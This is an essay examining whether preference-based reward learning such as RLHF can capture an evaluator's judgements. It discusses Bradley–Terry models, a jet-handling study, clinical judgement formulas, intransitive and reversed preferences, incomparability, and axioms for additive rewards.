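# Can one reward function capture what a person wants from a task?

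## The hidden reward that preference learning assumes

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for training a machine on a task that nobody can fully write down. A person, the evaluator, looks at pairs of behaviours and picks the better one in each. An algorithm fits a reward function, a rule that gives every step of behaviour a number, to these answers. A second algorithm then trains an agent to collect as much of that reward as it can. The best known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. These methods usually assume that the evaluator's answers come from a hidden reward function, which the first algorithm has to estimate.

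Preference learning looks attractive for a task like flying a fast jet. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) wanted to put jet pilots' handling skills, which take years to acquire, into software for planning and training. Experts can recognise good handling but cannot always explain it, so asking them to describe it would miss part of what they know. Collecting demonstrations would take a great deal of their time, whereas comparing two simulated flights is quick. So the researchers assume that an expert tends to prefer the flight with the higher total under a latent (unobserved) reward function, and that this function "represents their tacit understanding of the task".

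Two other remarks in the same paper are hard to reconcile with that sentence. The first is its central thesis, that no unambiguous model of good aircraft handling exists. Experts may agree that chasing another aircraft means trading quick reactions against smooth flight, but still have vague and differing ideas of what those properties are and how much each matters. One could handle the differences by fitting a separate reward function for each expert, which Bewley and colleagues propose as future work. Vagueness is harder to deal with, because if a single expert's notion of smoothness is vague, it isn't obvious that there is a definite function to find. The second remark, in a footnote, is that real expertise is probably part tacit and part explicit. The researchers proceed as if it were wholly tacit to see how far comparisons alone can go, and they expect practical applications to add some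 hand-coded expert knowledge.

### Rewards over steps of behaviour

Reinforcement learning divides behaviour into steps. At each step the agent is in a state and takes an action, and a new state follows. For the jet, the state consists of the positions, attitudes, velocities and accelerations of the aircraft and of a second, reference aircraft, and the action is a demand for pitch, roll, yaw and thrust. A state, an action and the next state make up one transition. A sequence of transitions is a trajectory, and a stretch of a trajectory is a segment. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

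The reward function gives each transition a number, which by default depends only on that transition. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Researchers often discount this sum so that later rewards count less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.9, and the third by 0.81. With a discount factor of 1, all rewards count equally. Training is a search for a policy with the highest expected return.

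In the jet study, an episode lasts 20 or 25 steps of about a second each, and the three tasks are following a straight flight path, chasing an erratic aircraft and making a landing approach. Data from real pilots would have been costly, so the researchers wrote a reward function for each task and had a program use it to answer the comparisons. In the chase, the function subtracts one point per step for each unit of distance from the ideal gap of 20, and 100 points for each step below the safe altitude of 50. It also penalizes rolling and losing sight of the other aircraft. The researchers spent several hours on these functions and say that many others would have been equally reasonable.

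The learning algorithms reconstructed the built-in rewards well. They received 1,000 comparisons over 200 flights, and the 30 features describing each transition included every feature that the built-in rewards used. Bewley and colleagues measured how much return an agent lost by training on the learned reward instead of the built-in one, as a fraction of what a random policy would lose. The median loss on the three tasks was about 1% or less for neural networks and between 4% and 12% for "reward trees", the small sets of readable rules that the study was meant to promote. The results held up fairly well when the program got up to about 20% of its answers wrong, and when it gave too little weight to the early part of a flight.

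This is evidence about the algorithms, not about experts. The researchers built a latent reward into the synthetic evaluator and left tests with real experts to future work, so the experiments could not have shown that an expert's tacit understanding is not a reward over transitions.

### From returns to answers

To get from a reward to an answer one needs a preference model, which turns the returns of two trajectories into the probability that the evaluator picks one over the other. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write G(A) and G(B) for the two returns. Then

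P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)) / β))

where β, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how error-prone the evaluator is. Equal returns give 50%. At temperature 1, a return difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. At temperature 2 the same difference of 1 gives only 62%, and as the temperature approaches zero the evaluator picks the higher return every time. The size of the returns doesn't matter, only the gap: 5 against 4 gives the same probability as 105 against 104.

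*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), derives the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that evaluators perceive rewards with noise. The evaluator perceives each option's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the option with the larger sum. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly at temperature 1.

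Fitting uses the formula to infer a reward function from the evaluator's answers. The algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, computes the probability it gives to each answer, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. If the candidate scores A one point above B, the penalty is about 0.31 when the evaluator chose A and about 1.31 when the evaluator chose B. The algorithm then adjusts the reward function to make the total penalty over all answers as small as it can.

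### How the method became standard

Several groups had fitted rewards to comparisons before 2017, mostly on small problems or with hand-coded features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method to deep neural networks. They wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Evaluators watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose one, called them equally good, or said they could not compare them. Meanwhile, the agent kept training on the current reward estimate and producing new clips, so data collection, reward fitting and training ran at the same time.

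With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons from people, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. In the best-remembered result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Across the experiments, evaluators gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

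This study gives some support to the idea of a hidden reward. Unlike the jet study, it used real people, and the agents trained by putting their answers through the formula mostly scored well. But the robotics tasks and games already had reward functions, and the contractors worked from a one- or two-sentence description of the task, so a summed reward was already known to exist for these tasks. The backflip had no such function. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, and with no true reward to compute, they could only check the result by looking at it.

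Later work used the same set-up. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, presents the framework of Christiano and colleagues as the way to bring human preferences into deep reinforcement learning. In language-model training, the evaluator compares two responses to the same prompt, and the reward function scores each response as a whole. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) study pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, and still assume an unobservable "ground-truth" reward over transitions. They call Bradley–Terry "a standard assumption" but acknowledge that it can be limiting. Their labels come from a built-in reward or a language model, not from people.

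The assumption of a hidden reward is older than machine learning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces it to rational choice theory in economics, which represents a person's preferences by assigning a single number to each outcome and treats choice as an attempt to maximise that number. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a critique of the whole approach, found that most of the alignment papers in its sample adopt the utility-maximisation framework.

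### Four claims in one assumption

To say that an evaluator's answers come from a latent reward is to make four claims at once:

- The evaluator has a settled ordering of the behaviours.
- A sum of transition rewards expresses that ordering.
- The evaluator's answers follow from that reward in the way the preference model lays down.
- The answers suffice to recover the reward.

Textbooks tend to combine these assumptions or divide them differently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states a single assumption, that a reward function exists whose differences give the answer probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitive preferences, a single scalar reward, probabilities that depend only on reward differences, and independence between pairs, and adds that these often fail in practice. Neither mentions the assumption that rewards add up over steps. Both are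 about language models, where the reward function scores a whole response, so there is nothing to add. For a flight or a landing, it is a substantial further assumption.

Zeng and colleagues define a settled ordering as one that is complete (the evaluator can rank any two options) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Both conditions can fail. When an evaluator said that two clips could not be compared, Christiano and colleagues left the pair out of the data. That is reasonable as engineering, but it excluded the answers most relevant to completeness from the fitting stage.

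The claim about sums implies that the evaluator trades off moments at fixed rates. Under the built-in reward for the chase, one second below the safe altitude lowers the total by exactly as much as flying five units too far away for all 20 seconds, whatever else happens on the flight. Many orderings don't obviously work this way. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, the forerunner of the jet study, distinguished the evaluator's latent "fitness", which scores a whole trajectory, from the reward function, which is a step-by-step proxy for it. They took the distinction from earlier work inspired by evolutionary biology, and they draw it because a reward also has to suit the way the agent learns and the structure of its environment. The reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning concerns whether a step-by-step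 reward exists for every goal worth having. In an appendix, Bewley and Lecue explain that the decomposition assumes the person judges each state and action independently and then performs an accurate, unweighted sum over the whole trajectory. They credit it with simplicity and mathematical convenience, but not with well-evidenced psychological validity.

The same appendix gives reasons to doubt that people's answers depend on the reward in the way the preference model requires. Someone watching a video may give extra weight to its end and its most intense moments, which psychologists call the peak–end rule. An evaluator may also judge a flight on things that aren't in the trajectory, marking it down for a crash that nearly happened or up for where it seemed to be heading. Bewley and Lecue showed their clips side by side on a loop with no time limit, to reduce the effect of memory.

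In such a case, it can be hard to tell which claim has failed, because the recorded answers look the same whichever it is. If the evaluator regards the extra weight on the ending as a slip of memory, the answers misreport a reward that may still be a sum. If the evaluator stands by that weight on reflection, because endings matter more in this task, a plain sum of the same step scores may not capture the evaluator's ordering.

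Christiano and colleagues also had to amend the formula. Bradley–Terry predicts that the error rate falls toward zero as the gap in returns grows, but people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance of a random answer. With that change, a return difference of 2 gives an 84% chance of choosing the better option instead of 88%, and the chance never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

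Comparisons cannot fully determine the reward, even in principle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that only reward differences are identifiable from pairwise data. For example, adding ten points to every step does not change the difference in reward between two clips of equal length. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, but gaps in the data can be worse. In the jet study, the best reward tree for the chase recovered the altitude threshold of 50 but not the ideal distance of 20, and the smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the flights and comparisons did not contain enough cases to draw the distinction.

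The jet study tested one of the four claims, that an algorithm can get close enough to the reward from a limited number of answers, and the algorithm mostly did. The other three were built into the synthetic evaluator, which had a settled ordering, an additive reward and, in the main experiments, perfectly reliable answers.

### A reward in the head, or a summary of judgements

People who accept the assumption can mean it literally or as an as-if claim. On the literal reading, the evaluator's mind puts a value on each step and adds the values up, and the evaluator's answers are a noisy report of the total. On the as-if reading, the claim is only that a reward function predicts the judgements, whatever produces them. Economists have the same dispute about preferences. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defends the view that preferences are real mental phenomena,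 as real as the electrons of physics, against the view that they are constructs for re-describing behaviour.

The literal reading has some support from neuroscience. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* reviews evidence from several fields that people weigh very different goods, such as food, money and safety, on one scale of value. Padoa-Schioppa (2015) points to neurons in two regions of the prefrontal cortex that encode the subjective value of goods on offer, and to the finding that lesions there disrupt economic choices. He was commenting on *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models*, which argues that people may choose as if they computed utilities even if they don't, and that choices alone cannot confirm that they compute them.

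Preference learning relies on comparisons, which are choices, and no number of choices can establish that a person has a reward in their head. The sceptical point therefore holds for preference learning whatever the brain turns out to do. The neural evidence also concerns the value of whole options. A brain could assign a value to each of two flights without scoring every second and adding up the scores.

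Most practitioners seem content with the as-if reading anyway. Christiano and colleagues "view" the fitted reward as a latent factor that explains the evaluator's judgements, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, is explicit that the Bradley–Terry model does not claim human values are "literally scalar or logistic". It recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. The jet researchers' phrase about representing tacit understanding could go either way. (Their own "as if" is about something else, the pretence that none of the expert's knowledge is explicit.)

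The as-if reading is easier to defend, but the fitted reward does more than summarise the person's judgements. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) describe a learned reward as an explanation of the person's revealed preferences, a norm for the agent, and the causal link between the two. An agent trained on the reward starts to produce behaviour that the evaluator has never judged, and there the estimate can fail even when a latent reward certainly exists. Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward for the game Pong only to comparisons from the start of training, using answers generated from the game's own score. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. If the reward is only a summary, there may also be no single function that fits both the judgements already collected and the ones the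 evaluator would make next. An as-if reward therefore has to fit the evaluator's judgements of the behaviour that training may lead to, as well as the answers already collected.

### A two-step landing

We can check such claims by hand in a small made-up case. An aircraft makes a landing approach in two steps, each either smooth or rough, so there are four possible approaches. The evaluator ranks smooth–smooth first and rough–rough second. Smooth–rough and rough–smooth tie for last, because this evaluator considers a change halfway through the worst outcome.

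## Does the person have a settled ordering to capture?

The evaluator in the landing example has a settled ordering because we wrote one down. A real pilot may not have one. People can be very good at telling things apart without having ranked them, and people who answer every question firmly sometimes give answers that no ranking fits.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge in twentieth-century philosophy comes mainly from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi points out that a cyclist knows how to keep their balance but usually cannot say how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. When we recognise a friend, we attend to the face and rely on its features without attending to them, so we often cannot list them. He cites experiments in which psychologists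 briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked.

*tacit knowledge* (2020), an essay on Polanyi, observes that his starting point defines the tacit only negatively, as whatever a person cannot tell. That leaves open what form the knowledge takes, and many of Polanyi's own examples don't involve ranking. A doctor recognises a disease, a taxonomist identifies an insect, and a witness picks a man out of an identification parade. The witness can do this without a view on which of two other men looks more like the one they picked. Similarly, a pilot may reliably sort landings into good and bad without a definite view on which of two good ones is better.

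Polanyi adds that a clue looks different once we isolate it from the whole. If that is true of flights, the same jolt may count differently in different flights. It would then be hard for step-by-step rewards to capture the pilot's ordering of whole flights, even if that ordering were fully settled.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the idea that skilled people act by consulting rules in their heads. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent can memorise them all and still play stupidly, because he also has to know when and how to apply them. If he were given further rules for applying the maxims, he would have to know how to apply those too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains, following a rule is itself something that people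 practise and get wrong, so it already takes intelligence and cannot be the source of it.

Ryle rejected the reply that the good player knows the maxims "implicitly", which he called a shuffle. The claim that a pilot implicitly knows a reward function looks very similar, at least when read literally. But he also held that standards of some kind govern a skilled performance, that one can in principle always explain why it tends to succeed, and that logicians can extract a formula from arguments that people already make well without it. A fitted reward could be a formula of that kind, which a researcher extracts from the pilot's judgements afterwards. This works only if the judgements are regular enough, which is an empirical question.

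### Formulas that outperformed the experts

The best evidence that expert judgement is regular enough comes from clinical psychology. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist saw only a patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic, so the ratings could be checked against those diagnoses.

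For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that clinician's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared how well the clinician and the weighted sum predicted the diagnoses. The weighted sum did better for 25 of the 29 clinicians, but the margin was small. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical weighted sum had 0.31. When Goldberg fitted the sums to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons. The task should have been hard for a simple sum because, according to clinical lore, psychotic and neurotic patients differed in complicated patterns among the scores.

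Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians get bored, tired and distracted, and a formula doesn't. A formula therefore gains by leaving out the clinician's random error, but it also loses any good judgement that isn't a weighted sum. He put the balance into an equation:

model's correlation − clinician's correlation = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses (0.46), and Rₛ is how well the clinician's own weighted sum predicts the clinician's ratings (0.77 for the typical clinician). G is the correlation between those two weighted sums (0.68), and C is the correlation between what each of them leaves unexplained (0.08). With these values the formula gains about 0.07 and loses about 0.05, for a net advantage of roughly 0.03. So the clinicians knew something that the sums missed, but they applied the rest of their knowledge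 so unevenly that the sums still predicted the diagnoses better.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, listed this result with four others and added two cruder kinds of formula. One used random weights, with only the direction of each cue fixed in advance, and the other gave every cue the same weight. The numbers are average correlations with the right answer.

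| What people had to predict | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

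The models of the judges were more accurate than the judges in all five cases, but models with random weights did about as well, and models with equal weights did better. Dawes concludes that the models succeed mostly because people know which cues matter and in which direction. A formula can therefore predict well even if its weights don't match how much each cue matters to the person.

The ellipses are the most awkward case for inferring a hidden reward from good predictions. The experimenters computed each ellipse's value by multiplying its features in pairs and adding the products, so the true rule was not a weighted sum of the features. Yet a plain sum with equal weights had a correlation of 0.97 with it. That suits a psychologist who only wants predictions, but training may lead an agent to exactly the cases where the sum and the true rule give different values.

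Dawes calls models like these "paramorphic", meaning that they simulate a judgement without describing how the person arrived at it, which is the as-if reading. The models also depend on people to choose and code the cues. Dawes knew of only one published study in which people did better than the models of them. In it, 43 loan officers had to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, against 72% for the models. Goldberg then rescaled some of the financial ratios and refitted the models, and 72% of the refitted models were more accurate than the loan officers they were based on.

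There are two reasons to doubt that these studies show experts have a settled ordering. First, Goldberg's clinicians had to place every patient on one scale, with a fixed share of patients at each step, so their answers formed a ranking whether or not they had one in mind. A clinician who found two patients impossible to compare could not record that. Second, Goldberg had the diagnoses as an outside standard, so he could call a departure from the clinician's opinion an improvement. With aircraft handling, the aim is to capture the pilot's judgement itself. If a formula disagrees with the pilot, it may have removed an error or missed something that matters, and often no further fact can settle which.

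### Cycles and reversals

No score can reproduce a cycle, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Sensible rules can produce cycles. Suppose a pilot compares manoeuvres for roughness, picks the gentler one if they differ by two points or more, and otherwise picks the quicker one. Manoeuvre A takes 10 seconds and has roughness 3, B takes 12 seconds and has roughness 2, and C takes 14 seconds and has roughness 1. The pilot prefers A to B and B to C, because each pair is close in roughness and the first is quicker. But A and C differ by two points, so the pilot prefers C to A. The pilot therefore has no ranking of the three, despite discriminating well between them and never hesitating. Psychologists call this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

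Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used gambles built for the purpose and reported that people show consistent and predictable cycles in their preferences under the right conditions. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that the finding stayed controversial because his statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reexamined his data and other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of cycles in individuals was lacking. Birnbaum (2010) tested the family of rules that predicts such cycles and found few people whose choices fitted any of them. *Risky decision making* (2016) also calls the earlier evidence "not decisive".

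A person's choices can form a cycle when added together even if their preferences are never cyclic at any one time. A pilot might rank three manoeuvres A–B–C on some days, B–C–A on others and C–A–B on the rest, equally often. Each ranking is consistent, but over many days the pilot chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

The same thing can happen when researchers pool the answers of many people. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Leaving out ties and pairs with few votes left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the results was cyclic. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty. So no single score for each model fits these votes exactly. But the misfit is small, and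 Xing acknowledges that it could come from mixing different people and prompts, so it is little evidence about whether any one voter had a ranking.

So I don't expect many people evaluating flights to have stable cycles in their preferences, although most of this research is on gambles, which differ from one another in far fewer ways than flights do.

Preference reversals are better established. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 261 male undergraduates pairs of bets, one with a high probability of winning and the other with a larger prize. The students first chose between the bets and later put a price on each one. Many who had chosen the bet they were likelier to win put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize.

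Lichtenstein and Slovic reproduce one student's answers and an interview with him, which show how firm such a reversal can be. The safer bet gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1 in 36 chance of losing 100. The riskier bet gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25 in 36 chance of losing 150. On average the two bets pay almost the same, about 386 and 385 points. He chose the safer bet all three times, but he bid 400 points for it each time and 500, 650 and 550 for the riskier one. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

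The student ranked the bets the same way every time within each format, so the difference between formats isn't noise. A reward fitted to his choices would rank the safer bet higher, while one fitted to his bids would rank the riskier bet higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who name a price start from the prize and adjust downward, whereas a choice has no natural starting point. They add that we need not call the behaviour irrational. They found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, and in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* they argue that the way people have to respond changes how they process the information, and so what they decide.

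Many psychologists have drawn a broader conclusion, that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it instead of recalling one they already had. This is compatible with Goldberg's results, because a formula can copy someone who constructs each answer from the same cues in the same way. But the formula can fail when a different question leads that person to construct the answer differently. An experienced pilot comparing landings presumably has more experience to draw on than a student pricing an unfamiliar bet, so the pilot's preferences might reverse less often, but this is an untested guess.

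### Neither better nor equal

Even a person whose preferences have no cycles or reversals may have gaps in their ordering. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, distinguish being indifferent between two options, such as an apple and a banana, from having no preference at all. A reward function can't represent this distinction because it compares options by number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

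The main argument that such gaps exist is the small-improvement argument, which the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have made well known. Suppose a pilot compares a quicker manoeuvre with a gentler one:

1. The pilot does not think the quicker manoeuvre better than the gentler one, or the gentler one better than the quicker one.
2. We shave half a second off the quicker manoeuvre and change nothing else. The pilot prefers this improved version to the original.
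3. If the two original manoeuvres were exactly equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The improved version would therefore be better than the gentler manoeuvre.
4. The pilot does not think that it is.
5. So the original manoeuvres were not equally good, and neither was better.

Raz calls options like these incommensurable. Chang argues that they can still be comparable, because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On either view, the pilot's ordering is incomplete, and giving each option a single number can't represent it faithfully.

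The argument depends on step 4, which can be challenged in several ways. One is that the pilot's answers might be noisy. Suppose both manoeuvres have a return of 5 and the improvement adds 0.2. Under Bradley–Terry at temperature 1, the pilot would choose the improved version over the gentler manoeuvre only 55% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, it would take nearly 800 answers to distinguish this from a coin toss, so a handful of undecided answers can't rule out noise.

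The pilot may also have a preference that the question doesn't reveal. The question leaves out whether there are passengers on board or another aircraft is in pursuit, and the pilot may stop hesitating once these details are known. Or the pilot may be sure that one manoeuvre is better without being able to tell which. These possibilities are easy to investigate and worth ruling out before concluding that the ordering has a gap.

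Vagueness is harder to remove. Bewley and colleagues suspected that experts' ideas of smoothness were vague, and a vague idea has several reasonable precise versions. The improved manoeuvre may rank above the gentler one on some versions and below it on others. Each version gives a complete ordering, but the pilot's understanding of smoothness doesn't determine which version is right. Philosophers disagree about whether apparent incommensurability is just vagueness of this kind. The answer makes little difference to someone fitting a reward, because either way a single function will contain rankings that the pilot does not hold.

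That may be tolerable. Bowling and colleagues point to 1962 work by Robert Aumann that develops a theory of utility without requiring completeness. In Aumann's theory, if the person prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets the higher number, but a higher number does not imply a preference. In the pilot's case, the improved manoeuvre must score above the original, and the gentler one can go above both, below both or in between. An agent that maximises such a function will never pick an option when the pilot would prefer another available one. But its choice between the quicker and the gentler manoeuvre depends on an arbitrary number, so that choice does not represent the pilot's view.

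### Checking a particular evaluator

The simplest check is to ask the same question twice, with other questions in between and the options on swapped sides. Someone who answers differently the second time may still have a settled ordering. Xing reanalysed 31,854 answers from 25 people who had to say which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, a task with a definite right answer. Their sensitivity varied by a factor of six. For the smallest difference in angle, Xing's fitted curves imply that the least sensitive person was right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. If each answer is independent of the last, the least sensitive person would repeat their earlier answer only about 52% of the time, and the most sensitive about 88%. The two would agree with each other about 60% of the time. Low agreement on close pairs is therefore normal, but it is more worrying when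 evaluators contradict themselves on pairs they had called clear.

Good agreement isn't enough either, as the student with the two bets shows. Catching a reversal requires changing the format, for example by having the pilot score flights one at a time on one day and compare them in pairs on another. Careless slips should produce reversals in both directions. If the reversals mostly favour one kind of flight, such as the quicker ones, the format is influencing the ranking, and more comparisons in the same format will not help.

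To test for cycles, the researcher can ask about all three pairs in a set of three options. An evaluator who tosses a coin for each answer will produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets. One who follows Bradley–Terry at temperature 1, with the options one point apart, will produce a cycle in about 13% of them, so a few cycles are to be expected. Their direction is more informative. Under Bradley–Terry, both directions are equally likely whatever the scores are, but the pilot with the two-point rule produces cycles in the same direction every time. The sets should include some like that pilot's, in which small differences in one respect add up to a large one, because randomly chosen flights may never trigger such a rule. Asking all three questions in one sitting also helps, because it gives the pilot less time to change their mind.

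When an evaluator calls two options equal, the researcher can improve one of them slightly and ask again. If the options really tie and the preference model is right, the improved version should beat the other option as often as it beats its own original. The improvement needs to be big enough to notice. If it raises the reward by 1 point at temperature 1, about 35 answers are usually enough to distinguish the predicted 73% win rate from an even split. An improvement of 0.2 points would require nearly 800.

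A failure here could mean that the pilot has no settled ordering or that the question didn't reveal it. A pilot can easily see that a manoeuvre has become half a second quicker, but weighing that half-second against gentleness is much harder. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice, and both can produce answers near 50–50. Response times help somewhat, since people in the task with the bars took an average of 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. A more direct check is to give the pilot more time, a slower replay or a description of the flight's purpose. A steady preference would then show that the pilot had an ordering that the first question missed. If the pilot remains undecided after several noticeable improvements, incomparability becomes the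 more likely explanation.

Finally, evaluators should be able to answer "cannot compare" as well as "equal", and researchers should keep both kinds of answer. How they treat undecided answers can change the result. In the Chatbot Arena data, 31% of votes were ties, and when Xing counted them as half a win for each side instead of dropping them, the evidence for cycles fell just short of the usual threshold. A "cannot compare" answer also shows where the fitted reward will rank two options that the evaluator declined to rank. The researcher can then try different reward values for that pair and see whether the trained agent's behavior changes.

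## When an ordering can be written as a sum of rewards

An evaluator can pass all of these checks and still have an ordering that no reward over transitions can express. Reinforcement learning researchers have long asked how far rewards can express what people want. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Reward in this sense is not the same as pleasure. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's report on a 2023 discussion with Sutton, gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training to reach a goal, where the reward comes from reaching the goal, however the training feels.

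Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that it is trivially true if the goal is to follow one particular policy, because a reward function can give +1 to every action the policy would take and −1 to every other action. The hypothesis is a much stronger claim if a goal also includes how good all the other behaviours are. An evaluator who compares imperfect flights is judging those other behaviours, so the stronger version is the one that matters for preference learning.

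### Utilities for whole flights

Bowling and colleagues set out to state exactly for which orderings the hypothesis is true. They start from four axioms that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The axioms concern lotteries, in which chance decides the outcome. In the landing example, a lottery might be a coin toss between smooth–smooth and smooth–rough.

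- Completeness, which now covers lotteries as well as flights: the landing evaluator has to be able to compare rough–rough for certain with the coin toss just described.
- Transitivity: an evaluator who prefers smooth–smooth to rough–rough, and rough–rough to smooth–rough, also prefers smooth–smooth to smooth–rough.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same alternative, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. An evaluator who prefers smooth–smooth to rough–rough still prefers it when each of them happens only on heads, and tails brings smooth–rough either way.
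- Continuity: if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. So there is some probability of smooth–smooth, with a mixed approach otherwise, that the evaluator finds exactly as good as rough–rough for certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an ordering satisfies all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the better lottery always has the higher expected utility. We can find these numbers from the break-even gambles. Suppose the landing evaluator's break-even probability is one in three. If we set smooth–smooth at 2 and the mixed approaches at −1, then rough–rough has to be 0, because a one-third chance of 2 and a two-thirds chance of −1 average out to 0. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer,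 but the ratios between differences in utility are fixed. For this evaluator, the gap between smooth–smooth and rough–rough is always twice the gap between rough–rough and a mixed approach.

Each of these utilities applies to a whole flight. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the theorem treats every trajectory as a separate item, however much two trajectories have in common. With ten possible transitions at each of 20 steps, there would be 10²⁰ unrelated utilities. Bowling and colleagues observe that one could always define a step's reward as the change in utility it brings, but this reward would depend on everything that happened before the step. A reward that depends only on the transition requires another axiom.

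### Adding the same step in front

Bowling and colleagues call their extra axiom temporal γ-indifference. It limits how an evaluator's preference between two histories (finite sequences of transitions), A and B, can change when the same transition t is put in front of both. If A is better than B by some amount, then t followed by A (written t·A) must be better than t·B by γ(t) times that amount. The factor γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t, so it is the same for every pair of histories. Adding t can therefore weaken the preference or remove it, but cannot reverse or strengthen it.

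An axiom about preferences can't mention amounts, so Bowling and colleagues express this with lotteries. The evaluator must be indifferent between these two:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

When γ(t) is 1, both are fair coin tosses. The transition t happens half the time in each, and the evaluator doesn't mind which of the two histories it comes before.

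Their theorem is that an ordering satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each transition such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h, where u gives the evaluator's utilities and the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, has utility 0. The proof that the axioms lead to this formula is short. In terms of utilities, the indifference between the two lotteries becomes

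u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

When B is the empty history, u(B) = 0 and t·B = t, so u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). The reward for a transition is therefore the utility of that transition on its own.

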